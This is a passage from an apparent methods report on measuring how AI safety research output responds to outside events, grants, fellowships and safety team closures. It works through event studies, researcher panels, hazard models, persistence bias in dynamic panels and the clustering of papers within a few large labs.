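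*How scientific research reacts to international public health emergencies* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) found that the number of papers on SARS, H1N1 flu, Ebola and Zika rose sharply after each outbreak, peaked within about two years and then declined. Papers on SARS, for example, peaked at 716 in 2004, the year after the outbreak ended. These are counts without a comparison group, but the pattern is consistent across the four diseases.

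Zhang and colleagues also reported that a second Ebola emergency, declared in 2019, brought no increase, but their data ended that year, which was probably too soon to tell. *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease*, a later review, shows Ebola papers peaking at nearly 800 in 2020. It attributes the peak to the outbreak behind the 2019 emergency, although by then COVID-19 was also drawing attention to dangerous viruses of every kind.

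A response can also take decades to appear. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain left far more radioactive fallout in some parts of Sweden than in others. *Inventing Green* (Mehic, 2026) compared 284 municipalities and found no clear change in green patenting for about 20 years. From 2007 onwards, one standard deviation more fallout was associated with about 12 per cent more green patents per person, while total patenting did not change. The increase came from inventors who had been under 20 in 1986. The 12 per cent estimate is uncertain because Mehic used log(1+y) to handle zero counts. If an AI scare mainly influences what teenagers decide to study, a two-year study of working researchers will miss the effect.

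### Checks before believing a result

The team should repeat its analysis with false event dates. When Nee and colleagues tested false start dates of January 2023, 2024 and 2025 for the mathematics surge, they got gaps of 1.1, 1.9 and −6.6 per cent. The gap for the actual date is larger, at 11.9 per cent, but the method can evidently be wrong by more than 6 per cent when nothing special has happened.

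A study should also repeat the analysis on other fields. Mathematics had the largest break of 15 fields, relative to how well the method had fitted each one beforehand. If all 15 were equally likely to rank first, mathematics would do so with a probability of 1 in 15, or 6.7 per cent. A comparison of 15 fields cannot give a lower probability than this, so a team that wants to reach 5 per cent needs at least 20 fields.

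Some of these fields should share in the AI boom but have little to do with the event. Protein structure prediction is one example, because the pause letter gave researchers no reason to write more about it. If the number of papers on that topic jumps as much as the number of safety papers, the boom is a better explanation than the letter. The label audit should cover months before and after the event, because authors may adopt its vocabulary without changing their work.

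Events that happen close together are easier to separate when the outcome responds sooner than papers do. If worried researchers apply for safety grants within six weeks, the responses to the pause letter and the extinction statement do not overlap. Applications also depend on which calls are open, so the best source is a general science funder that accepts proposals all year. The outcome is then the share of its proposals that are about safety. Job moves take longer because of notice periods and hiring rounds, but they can still come before the first paper.

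## Following individual researchers into and out of safety work

A lab can publish more safety papers because its own researchers changed topic, because it hired new graduates, or because it recruited safety researchers from another lab. A funder who wants the field to grow cares which of these happened, since recruiting from another lab may add nothing to the field's total. Panel data that follow individual researchers from year to year can distinguish these causes, which the lab's yearly paper count combines.

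### Where a lab's extra papers come from

The hypothetical lab below publishes 30 safety papers in one year and 48 two years later. The team divides credit for each paper among its authors.

| Researchers who ... | At this lab: before | At this lab: after | Anywhere: before | Anywhere: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 20 | 26 | 20 | 26 |
| Were new to research | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Came from other labs | 0 | 14 | 12 | 14 |
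| Left for other labs | 8 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Left research | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 48 | 42 | 55 |

The lab gained 18 papers, but the people in the table wrote only 13 more in total. The other five are a net transfer to the lab, because its recruits used to write 12 papers elsewhere and its leavers now write seven elsewhere. Even 13 is only a rough estimate of the field's gain, because other labs may have filled the posts that the recruits left, and some of the new researchers might have gone into safety without this lab.

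The six extra safety papers from people who stayed could also reflect higher output rather than a change of topic. If their total output rose from 100 to 104 papers and the safety share rose from 20 to 25 per cent, about five of the six came from a change of topic. If their total rose to 130 and the share stayed at 20 per cent, all six came from higher output, which AI writing and coding tools could easily cause.

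### What counts as a switch

The simplest definition of a switch is a researcher's first safety paper. A stricter one requires safety to reach some share of the person's output, and a third measures how far the text of new papers is from the text of old ones. These four invented researchers show how much the choice matters:

| Papers before | Papers after | First safety paper | Safety share of at least 25% | Large change in text |
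|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on efficient training | 19 on efficient training, 1 on safety | Yes | No | No |
| 6 on explaining models' answers | 6 on using such explanations to detect deception | Yes | Yes | No |
| 8 on translation | 8 on protein structure | No | No | Yes |
| 4 on image recognition | 2 on image recognition, 2 on tests for dangerous abilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four switched by the first definition and two by each of the others, but not the same two.

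Labelling errors affect the first definition most. If a classifier wrongly marks 1 per cent of non-safety papers as safety papers, a researcher with 20 papers, none of them on safety, has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false safety paper (1 − 0.99^20). Requiring two safety papers cuts that to under 2 per cent, provided the errors are independent. The second definition avoids much of this problem, but the team should calculate the share over about three years, because one person's share can vary widely from year to year.

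*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a scientist has moved by comparing the journals a paper cites with those the scientist cited before. This works across the sciences, but AI researchers of every kind cite the same few conferences, so the measure could show little change when someone moves from faster training to detecting deception. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026), in a review of earlier work, describes another method, which groups each scientist's papers by shared references and counts a switch whenever two consecutive papers fall in different groups. This method would count a switch with every paper by a researcher who alternates between two old topics.

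Distance from past work also doesn't show which field a researcher has moved into, as the move from translation to proteins illustrates. To measure movement towards safety, the team can calculate how similar each paper is to a fixed set of safety papers from before the policy. If the team updated that set every year, changes in the set could make researchers seem to move towards safety even if their own work stayed the same.

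### The chance of a first safety paper

With a definition in hand, the team can model when researchers enter the field. For the first-paper definition, the usual choice is a hazard model, which estimates the chance of an event among people to whom it hasn't yet happened:

ln[ h(i,t) / (1 − h(i,t)) ] = α(t) + β1 · Near(i,t−1) + β2 · Stage(i,t) + β3 · Fund(i,t−1) + β4 · Coll(i,t−1) + β5 · ln Papers(i,t)

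Here h(i,t) is the probability that researcher i publishes a first safety paper in year t, given that they had published none before. Near is how similar the researcher's earlier papers are to safety research, Stage is the number of years since their first publication, Fund is the safety funding available to them, Coll is the amount of safety work by their colleagues, and α(t) is the year effect. The model includes only researchers who published in year t, and each one leaves the data after their first safety paper.

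If 1 per cent of researchers enter safety work each year and β3 is 0.4 for those whose university has a new safety programme, their yearly chance of entering rises to about 1.5 per cent. Their chance of entering within five years rises from 4.9 to 7.2 per cent.

The equation should include the number of papers each researcher writes, because those who write more have more chances to write one about safety. If each paper has a 1 per cent chance of being about safety, someone who writes one paper a year has a 1 per cent chance of entering safety work that year, and someone who writes ten has a 9.6 per cent chance. Without this term, a tool that doubled everyone's output would make it look as if many researchers had switched to safety.

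The effect of funding may also depend on career stage. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) reports a survey experiment that offered American academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer grants made respondents more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. The team should therefore let β3 differ between junior and senior researchers.

The coefficient on colleagues is the hardest to interpret. A department may hire a safety researcher because its other members are already becoming interested in safety, or one event may influence all of them. Counting only the safety papers that colleagues wrote before joining the department helps with the problem of shared events but not with the hiring problem.

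Adding a fixed effect for each researcher does not work in this model either, although it would in a panel of yearly counts. The outcome for everyone who switches is a run of 0s followed by a single 1, so within each person's record, anything that tends to grow over time, such as funding, will seem to predict the switch. A team that wants fixed effects should use each researcher's yearly safety share as the outcome instead.

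### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on how far funding shifts individual researchers' choice of topic comes from biomedicine. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied requests for applications at the NIH. In the agency's ordinary competitions, scientists propose their own topics. A request for applications sets money aside for a single competition on a topic the agency has chosen, such as new technologies for studying the microbes in the human body. Scientists whose past work is further from the topic have to change their research more to enter, so their decisions about whether to apply show how they weigh money against familiar work.

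To measure that distance, Myers used the algorithm that finds related articles in PubMed, the database of biomedical papers. It scores two documents a and b by the topics they share:

Sim(a,b) = Σ w(j,a) · w(j,b), where w(j,a) = λ(j,a) · √(1/f(j))

λ(j,a) rises with the number of times topic j occurs in document a, and f(j) is how common the topic is across all documents. Rarer topics count for more. If two documents mention two topics equally often, and one topic is 100 times rarer than the other, the rarer topic adds about 100 times as much to the score.

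Myers then matched roughly 140,000 scientists with the requests they could have answered, giving 20.2 million pairs. On average, a scientist applied to about 5.5 of every 10,000 requests. In one version of the model, that figure rose by 17.5 when a request was one standard deviation more similar to the scientist's past work, and by 4.1 when it offered one standard deviation more money. In other versions that also measured both in standard deviations, similarity had roughly three to nine times as large an effect as money.

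More money also attracts rivals, which makes entering less worthwhile. Myers allowed for this by predicting every scientist's chance of applying and adding up the predictions to get the number of competitors each should expect. Without that step, the estimated effect of money falls from 4.1 to 2.4. A safety funder who doubles a prize and sees few extra applicants could also overlook the added competition and wrongly conclude that researchers care little about money.

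The response is also concentrated among close neighbours. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Together, the two responses imply that changing a scientist's direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces, puts this at an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting level of about $330,000 a year. If each doubling of funding moves a scientist the same distance, doubling it once moves them half a standard deviation, and increasing it by 40 per cent moves them about a quarter.

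One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers illustrates it with a team that had tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The examples of the team's next project span two standard deviations: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a DNA vaccine for a monkey virus related to HIV, and a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses. A virologist could take up any of them without leaving virology.

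The estimate may be too high if the NIH tends to choose topics that scientists dislike whatever their background. Staff told Myers that they used requests to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, and a gap may exist because the topic is dull or risky. Part of the fourfold increase would then compensate scientists for that. Congress also influences the choice, and its requests may favour promising topics, which would lower the estimate.

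Myers also estimated how productive targeted grants were and found that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue them. Repeating the study on recent data would be harder, since NIH's *Introducing Highlighted Topics* (2025) announced a reduction in highly specific funding calls.

Switching is probably cheaper in AI than in biomedicine, where a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs over $100,000, because safety and capabilities researchers use much the same code and hardware. But someone who leaves a company to do safety research on a grant may give up a large salary. The finding that switching is concentrated among researchers already working on similar topics seems more likely to apply to AI than the fourfold figure. A call for work on detecting deception will mostly attract people who already study how models reach their answers, and counting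 each of them as having switched to safety would exaggerate how far research had moved.

### Applicants move whether or not they win

Myers's model covers the decision to apply. Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, followed scientists after they applied to 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research from 2011 to 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. They used software to compare the text of the call with the titles and abstracts of each scientist's papers from five years before the call to five years after.

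Mancuso and Broström matched the applicants with Swedish scientists who worked in the same fields but had not applied. After the call, applicants' papers moved towards its topic by 0.12 standard deviations more than those of the matched scientists. Rejected applicants moved by almost the same amount, 0.116. Winners did not move significantly more than rejected applicants (the estimated difference was −0.016), and they did not publish significantly more either. The shift levelled off from about the third year, so a delayed response among winners is unlikely to explain the result.

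One explanation is that writing the proposal drew applicants into the topic. They read the literature, found collaborators and developed ideas that they pursued with other money when the foundation turned them down. Mancuso and Broström favour this account. But applicants may have been heading for the topic anyway, and applied because they already had relevant unpublished work under way. The matched scientists followed parallel paths in the five years before the call, but this is weak evidence against the second explanation because the matching partly made them similar. In the journal version, *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (2026), Mancuso and Broström say they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

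If writing a proposal draws researchers into safety work, a call for safety research is worth more to a funder than a comparison of winners and losers would suggest, because it draws in the losers too. If applicants were already moving into safety work, the call may have changed very little. Any change may also be temporary. Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape* reports that a study of Swiss and Norwegian grants concluded that targeted calls don't shift what scientists study in the longer term.

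### Researchers who move because a topic becomes risky

Li and colleagues studied scientists who changed topic under pressure. From around 2018, the American government scrutinized researchers with links to China more closely. Li's team identified 6,926 scientists in the United States who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013, and compared them with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators all came from other countries.

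From 2019, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second, after accounting for earlier differences between them, and moved further from its usual topics. Scientists began changing topics before they won new grants, so they were not simply doing what a new funder had paid for.

Scientists who changed topic lost less funding, and among those who moved furthest, Li and colleagues found no significant gap in federal funding between the two groups. This doesn't show that moving protected anyone, because scientists chose whether to move, and those with good prospects elsewhere may have been the most willing to do so. The pattern also did not hold in the most politically sensitive fields or among junior scientists.

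AI researchers could enter safety because they lost funding elsewhere, for example if a government cut other grants or a company closed its research on a neighbouring topic. A study would then wrongly attribute their move to a safety programme that started in the same year. To catch this, the researcher panel should record what each newcomer stopped doing and whether money for that earlier topic had fallen.

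### What newcomers bring with them

A funder also needs to know whether researchers who switch topics do useful work. Alnor distinguishes specialisation from experience, which earlier studies had conflated. Specialisation is the share of a researcher's past work that is on a topic, and experience is the amount of that work. A postdoc whose five papers are all on heart transplants is more specialised than a professor with 25 papers on transplants and 25 on other subjects, but the professor has more experience.

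Alnor calculated both for the teams behind nearly a million biomedical papers. Each was associated with a higher chance that a paper would be among the 5 per cent most cited, and the association was much stronger for experience. This is a correlation, and citations are an imperfect measure of whether safety research reduces harm. Still, it suggests that a capabilities researcher who joins an established safety group may be better placed than one who starts alone, because the team's experience includes every member's.

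Suppose 10 of a researcher's first 20 papers are about safety and the next 20 are about capabilities. The safety share of all their papers falls from 50 to 25 per cent, but the person still knows how to do safety research and could return to it. The panel dataset should include the cumulative number of safety papers as well as the recent share, so that a temporary absence doesn't look like a loss of skill.

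### Fellowships and training programmes

Safety fellowships such as MATS, which pairs participants with experienced safety researchers, try to bring people into the field directly. A programme can easily count how many of its alumni work in safety, but almost everyone who applies is already inclined towards it. If the safety share of fellows' papers was 5, 10 and 20 per cent in the three years before they applied, a rise to 40 per cent afterwards would only continue the yearly doubling.

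Comparing a fellowship's participants with the applicants it narrowly rejected gives a better estimate of its effect than counting participants who go on to do safety research. Suppose a fellowship costs $3 million and admits 60 people, 45 of whom are doing safety research two years later. Of the 60 highest-ranked applicants it rejected, 33 are also doing safety research. The comparison implies that only 12 of the 45 are doing so because of the fellowship, at a cost of $250,000 each. By counting all 45, the programme could report a cost of about $67,000 per safety researcher.

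Selectors probably favour people who are already firmly committed to safety, which would make that estimate of the fellowship's effect too high. As with grants, a fairer comparison would be between candidates just above and just below a cut-off in interview scores, or between winners and losers of a lottery among borderline candidates.

Reapplication instead biases the estimate downward. If 15 of the 60 rejected applicants enter a later cohort, the share who ever took part differs by only 75 percentage points between the accepted and rejected groups. Dividing the 20-point gap in safety work by 0.75 gives an effect of about 27 points, assuming that a later place helps as much as an earlier one.

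One cohort of this size is also too small, since the team could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Programmes with similar selection rules would benefit from pooling their records, including rankings of rejected applicants.

None of this measures the effect of applying, which the Swedish results suggest could be considerable. To measure it, a programme could invite a random half of a list of suitable doctoral students to apply. The team would then compare all the invited students with all the others, whether or not they applied. But the study would have to be large. If invitations raised the share who later do safety research from 10 to 13 per cent, it would need nearly 1,800 students in each half to detect the increase reliably.

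### When a researcher stops publishing

Some of the people a programme helps most will vanish from the data, because they take jobs at companies that publish little. Dropping them from the comparison can be badly misleading. Here are 100 invented fellows and 100 narrowly rejected applicants three years after the decision:

| | Fellows | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | 50 | 40 |
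| Publishing only other research | 20 | 45 |
| Not publishing | 30 | 15 |

Among people who still publish, 71 per cent of fellows and 47 per cent of rejected applicants work on safety, a gap of 24 points. With people who don't publish included, the gap could be anywhere from −5 to 40 points. It would be −5 if none of the unpublished fellows and all of the unpublished rejected applicants were doing safety research, and 40 if the reverse were true. Counting everyone who doesn't publish as having left the field gives a gap of 10 points, but this wrongly excludes fellows who do safety research at secretive companies.

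Job records can narrow this range. If they show that 18 of the 30 silent fellows and six of the 15 silent rejected applicants have safety jobs, the totals become 68 and 46, a gap of 22 points. When a job title doesn't make clear what someone works on, a short survey may help classify them. The team should report a range to account for anyone who remains unclassified.

A study that follows individual researchers also has to decide how long someone must go without publishing to count as having left. Li and colleagues used three years. By that rule, 8 per cent of the scientists with Chinese collaborators had stopped by the end of 2021, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Any comparison of topics or citations after that date covers only those who remained, and may miss the people most affected by the pressure.

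Counting researchers as gone after a shorter gap in publications gives faster answers but more false exits. If an active researcher has a 30 per cent chance of publishing nothing in a given year, and the years are independent, a one-year rule wrongly counts 30 per cent of active researchers as gone, while a three-year rule counts about 3 per cent. The three-year rule is slow for a field that changes this quickly, since a researcher who joined a company in 2025 and stopped publishing would not count as having left until 2028. Employment records show the move within months, so the team should treat "took a job that doesn't lead to publications" as a separate outcome from the start, and reserve "left research" for people known to be doing work other than research.

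## Measuring whether a shift in a lab's research lasts

Suppose a one-year grant of $1 million leads a lab to write ten extra safety papers. If the lab then returns to its old output, each extra paper cost $100,000. If half of the increase persists each year, the lab writes five extra papers the next year and two or three the year after. The total, including the first ten, eventually reaches about 20, at $50,000 each. Similarly, a government might repeal a testing requirement after two years and find that companies have either kept or closed the testing teams they created. A study that ends when the grant or rule does can't distinguish these outcomes.

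### Past work or lasting differences

Labs that did a lot of safety work last year usually do a lot this year. Past work may cause more of it by leaving a lab with trained staff, reusable code and a reputation that attracts recruits. Or the lab may always have cared more about safety, which would explain its work in both years. Temporary funding has lasting effects only if past work causes more work. Otherwise, the lab's output returns to its old level when the funding ends.

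Lasting differences between labs can look like an effect of their past work. Suppose half of all labs have an 80 per cent chance of publishing a safety paper in any year and the other half have a 20 per cent chance, regardless of what they published before. Labs that published one last year then have a 68 per cent chance of doing so this year, and the rest have a 32 per cent chance. One safety paper seems to double the chance of another, but paying a lab in the second group to write one would leave its later chance at 20 per cent.

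Economists call the real effect "true state dependence" and the imitation "spurious state dependence," as Heckman (1981) explains in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*. One of his examples is a dispute over whether short-term job policies lower unemployment in the long run. One side argued that they do, because people who stay in work keep gaining experience. The other argued that such policies have no lasting effect, because some people are simply more prone to unemployment.

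Heckman also describes cases where the effect of experience builds up over an unbroken period of the same activity and vanishes when that period ends, as a safety team's know-how might if the team broke up. In other cases, a person's inclinations drift for reasons unrelated to past behaviour, as a lab's might under a new research director. A lab fixed effect removes permanent differences between labs but not this drift, so five years of safety research under a director who favours it could be mistaken for an effect of past work.

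In his own data on married women's employment, the unmeasured differences did change over time. Past employment still made later employment more likely for women beyond their childbearing years, but methods that handled the differences badly greatly overstated the effect.

### A one-year boost in the car study's model

The car study's equation can show how long a push would last. Keeping only the part about a lab's own past work:

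PAPERS(i,t) = η(i) · K(i,t−1)^β

K is the lab's stock of safety papers, which again depreciates by 20 per cent a year. η(i) is the lab's lasting inclination towards safety work, and β is the effect of past work.

A lab that publishes 20 safety papers every year has a stock of 100, since the 20 it adds replace the 20 it loses. If a grant brings ten more papers for one year, the stock rises to 80 + 30 = 110. With the car study's elasticity of 0.306, the lab publishes 20 × 1.1^0.306 = 20.6 papers the next year, about 0.6 more than without the grant. The increase then shrinks by about 14 per cent a year.

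The table gives the extra papers in each year after the grant for three values of β:

| β | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | All later years together, from year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.306 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 4.3 |
| 0.426 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 7.2 |
| 0.883 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.67 | 1.63 | 1.59 | 74 |

From the same car patents, Aghion and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.306 with their own estimator, 0.426 with the standard fixed-effect Poisson method, and 0.883 when they used each firm's patenting before the sample period to stand in for its fixed effect. They suspect that the last method did not fully control for lasting differences between firms. Ten papers from a grant would lead to about four more papers under the lowest estimate and more than 70 under the highest. It would take nearly 30 years for half of those 70 to appear,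 which is far too long for a forecast about AI.

The assumed 20 per cent loss matters less than β does. If the stock lost 40 per cent a year and β stayed the same, the first year's gain would be about 1.2 papers instead of 0.6, but it would fade faster and the total gain would hardly change.

Path dependence amplifies the effect of permanent support more than that of temporary support. If lasting support immediately raises safety output by 10 per cent and β is 0.306, the growing stock of past safety output eventually brings the increase to about 15 per cent. Similarly, in projections by Aghion and colleagues, a 40 per cent rise in fuel prices did much less to help clean patents catch up when they held the stocks of past patents at their 2005 levels.

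### Why short panels understate persistence

The problem is easiest to explain in a linear model, where this year's output is a lab fixed effect plus ρ times last year's output plus an error. Here ρ is the persistence. A fixed-effect regression over T years underestimates it, and in a large panel the bias is roughly:

bias ≈ −(1 + ρ) / (T − 1)

The bias arises because the fixed effect compares each year with the lab's own average. An unusually good year raises that average and makes the other years look worse, so good years seem to precede bad ones. With ρ = 0.5 and six years, the bias is about −1.5 / 5 = −0.3, so the estimate comes out near 0.2. The six years exclude the first year of data, which is used only as the previous year for the second. In the lecture notes *Dynamic Linear Panel Data Models*, Walsh counts that year too, so the divisor there is T − 2.

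Adding labs doesn't correct the underestimate of persistence. In *Nearly Unbiased Estimation in Dynamic Panel Data Models*, Carree (2002) simulated panels with a true persistence of 0.5. With six periods, the average estimate was 0.22 for 20 units and 0.23 for 100. With ten periods and 100 units, it was 0.34.

If persistence is really 0.5, a boost of ten papers leads to ten more in later years. A team that relied on an estimate of 0.23 would expect only three more and might advise a funder against a worthwhile temporary grant.

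The same problem affects the car study's model, but the figure of −0.3 does not apply exactly because that model is not linear and uses a stock of past work. Chudik, Pesaran and Yang (2016) derive a more general formula that also covers explanatory variables that depend on past outcomes, as a stock does. Labelling errors in the stock can also bias the estimate in either direction.

Leaving out the fixed effects causes the opposite error, because lasting differences then count as persistence. *Dynamic Panel Data Models in Python* (Mendez, 2026) estimates the persistence of employment at 140 British firms from 1976 to 1984 as 0.962 without fixed effects, 0.626 with them, and 0.927 with a method that uses earlier years as instruments. Half of a change in employment would therefore disappear after 18, 1.5 and 9 years, respectively. The true persistence plausibly lies between the first two estimates.

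### Remedies and the data they need

The quickest remedy is to calculate the bias and remove it. For six periods, Carree suggests:

corrected ρ = 0.207 + 1.349 × estimated ρ

This turns 0.226 into 0.51. The correction worked on average even with five units, but the typical error was 0.28, so a single study of five labs could easily produce an estimate of 0.2 or 0.8. With 20 units the typical error was 0.13. Bruno (2005) also found that, when there were few units, corrected estimates did better than estimates that used earlier years as instruments. His version allows for gaps in the data, which would help with labs founded halfway through the panel. However, Carree's formula leaves out other explanatory variables and assumes that each unit has long fluctuated around a steady level, which doesn't fit safety research because it has been growing too fast.

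The team could instead measure each lab's lasting inclination toward safety research by the average number of safety papers it published before the sample begins. *Individual effects and dynamics in count data models* proposes this method for counts such as patents, and it performed well in simulations. But it was poorly suited to clean car patents, and so few safety papers appeared before 2020 that most labs would have an average of zero.

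The car study's estimator avoids this problem by using later years to estimate each firm's inclination. Aghion and colleagues checked it by using the fitted model to reproduce the totals of clean and dirty patents from 1986 to 2005. It tracked them better than the two other methods did, especially towards the end. This favors 0.306 over 0.883, though a model can match the totals and still be wrong about how much of a firm's output comes from past work. A team studying AI labs would need many years of data in which each lab's inclination stayed the same, and a merger or a new chief executive could change it.

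Instruments from earlier lags do not require a record from before the sample. The team subtracts last year's equation from this year's, which removes the fixed effect:

y(t) − y(t−1) = ρ · [y(t−1) − y(t−2)] + ε(t) − ε(t−1)

Here y is output and ε is the error. Last year's output contains last year's error, so an ordinary regression is still biased. But output from two years ago helps predict last year's change and came before both errors, so it can serve as an instrument.

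This method works only if errors in different years are unrelated. A project that produces papers two years in a row would violate that assumption, and so would a classifier that mislabels the same series of papers every year. Walsh recommends testing whether the errors are related. The method also needs many labs, because the number of instruments grows quickly with the number of years. Six years of data can supply ten instruments, which is more than the number of companies that train the most capable models.

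The instruments are also weak when output is very persistent, since the old level is then a poor predictor of the next change. A common extension works better in this case, but it assumes that a lab's distance from its long-run level is unrelated to that level. This assumption fails for a young company that is still building up a large safety programme, which is far below its long-run level because that level is high.

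More years of data would reduce the bias without any of these assumptions. Using quarterly counts for the same six years helps less. A persistence of 0.5 a year corresponds to 0.84 a quarter. Over 24 quarters, the exact formula for the bias implies an estimate of about 0.75 a quarter, or 0.32 a year. That is closer to 0.5 than the 0.22 from six yearly figures, but no closer than the estimate from ten yearly figures. Quarterly counts also rise and fall with conference deadlines.

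### Pushes that end

A temporary outside influence on a lab gives more direct evidence, because the study team can observe what the lab does when that influence ends. The best cases are a grant that expires on a date fixed in advance and a donor who runs out of money for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suppose grantees and similar labs each average 20 safety papers a year before the grant. During the grant, the grantees average 30 and the other labs 22, so the effect is eight papers a year. Three years after the last payment, the grantees average 26 and the other labs 24. The difference is now two papers a year, so a quarter of the effect has lasted. Tracking the winners and losers of a grant lottery after the funding ends would give the same measure with a fairer comparison.

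Papers begun under the grant may appear a year or more after it ends, and evaluators who check too early would count them as evidence that the shift lasted. Evaluators also need to know who paid for the later work. If a lab used its first results to win another grant, it has kept up its research, but the first funder should not conclude that the lab's safety work would continue without grants.

If a funder ended a grant because the lab had lost interest, a later fall in output does not show that the grant had sustained the work.

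### Safety teams that closed or moved

Researchers can study the opposite kind of shock when a company closes a safety team. Safety research output should decline gradually if the lab's methods and code sustain it, but may drop as soon as the team breaks up if the research depends on those people working together.

OpenAI has the longest record of such changes. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists several, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes one in more detail. Google moved a safety team in September 2026 without closing it, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

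| Date | Change | What the researchers did next |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, a team to which it had promised 20 per cent of its computing power | Co-leader Jan Leike joined Anthropic and co-leader Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence; others joined OpenAI's wider research division |
| October 2024 | OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team | Its leader, Miles Brundage, had resigned |
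| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team | All seven employees moved to other teams; the leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist |
| July 2026 | OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader | Head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke left; Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis |
| September 2026 | Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind | The team joined the department that handles lobbying and public policy |

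The turnover continued after the July merger. *Axios' OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief futurist was among the departures in August. *ABC News' OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the company fired three safety researchers in October for what it called a breach of trust, and that the three accused it of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

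These events are hard to use as natural experiments because the companies chose them. Superalignment closed after its leaders left, and a former researcher told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". If safety work was already shrinking, the closure was a symptom of the decline. An event study should therefore include data from well before the closure and use the first departures as a second possible start date.

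A team's name is also a poor guide to its research. TNW calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but Platformer describes its job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity, so closing it may not have reduced the number of safety experiments. Google's reorganisation would lower a count of DeepMind's responsibility staff by about 90 even if they all kept doing the same work. A panel that treats Google as one company is therefore more reliable here.

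Sometimes it isn't clear whether a team has closed. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) records that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each area of risk all reported to Jain. A researcher should code what changed in people's tasks and reporting lines, and run the analysis both with and without the event.

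Merging a safety team into a research division could also increase safety work. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, argued that the July merger would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a team inside research has less power to delay a launch. Paper counts don't measure influence over launches, but they can show whether former safety staff moved into grey or capabilities research.

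Superalignment is the best of these cases to study now, because more than two years have passed. A team could list everyone who wrote papers with the group, match them with other OpenAI researchers who had similar records, and compare the two sets' later papers and jobs. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The changes of summer 2026 are too recent, and came so close together that their effects would be hard to separate.

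### Researchers who take their work elsewhere

When researchers change labs, the effect of a push toward safety research can fade at one lab and continue at another. Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic to continue the kind of research he had led at OpenAI. A study of OpenAI alone would count his move as a loss of safety research, and a study of Anthropic alone might attribute the gain to Anthropic's own policies.

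The car study found spillovers between firms, but measured them by the countries where inventors worked. Many leading AI labs have offices in the same few cities, so location would barely distinguish them. Records of when researchers changed jobs are more useful. For each lab, the team can count the safety papers that new arrivals wrote before joining, then test whether the lab's existing staff go on to do more safety research. Measuring only existing staff's research keeps the newcomers' own papers from being counted as a spillover.

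Suppose five researchers who write ten safety papers a year move from lab A to lab B, and keep writing ten:

| Safety papers per year | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A, staff who stayed | 20 | 19 |
| Lab B, existing staff | 10 | 13 |
| The five who moved | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 40 | 42 |

The two labs together gained two papers. B's existing staff gained three, which may be spillover, and A lost one, perhaps because experienced colleagues left.

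Lab B may have hired the five researchers because it was already expanding its safety work. Moves that follow an unexpected closure are better evidence than ordinary recruitment, because the lab that closed the team set the timing. The researchers still choose where to go, so the evaluators should check whether safety work at the receiving labs was rising before they arrived.

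## Drawing conclusions when a few labs do most of the work

A study that compares labs may include thousands of papers but only a handful of labs. The five companies that Strauss and colleagues tracked published 1,527 papers on generative AI in just over five years, with credit divided among co-authors' employers, and Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of them. One decision by a new research director at DeepMind could shift hundreds of papers toward safety. A team that counted each of those papers as separate evidence would be far too confident in its estimate.

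### How much information the papers contain

When every paper from a lab gets the same treatment, the true variance of an estimate is larger than the standard formula implies by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) · r

Here m is the number of papers per lab and r is the correlation between papers from the same lab. With 1,527 papers spread evenly over five labs, m is about 305. If r is only 0.05, the factor is 1 + 304 × 0.05 = 16.2. The true standard error is therefore about four times the reported one, and the 1,527 papers contain about as much information as 94 independent ones. More papers from these labs would hardly help, because five labs with this correlation can never provide more information than 5 / 0.05 = 100 independent papers.

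The real labs differ greatly in size, which reduces the effective sample size further. The average paper comes from a lab with about 712 papers, and using 712 for m leaves the equivalent of only 42 independent papers. Giving each lab equal weight would bring this back to 84, but the estimate would then describe the average lab instead of the average paper.

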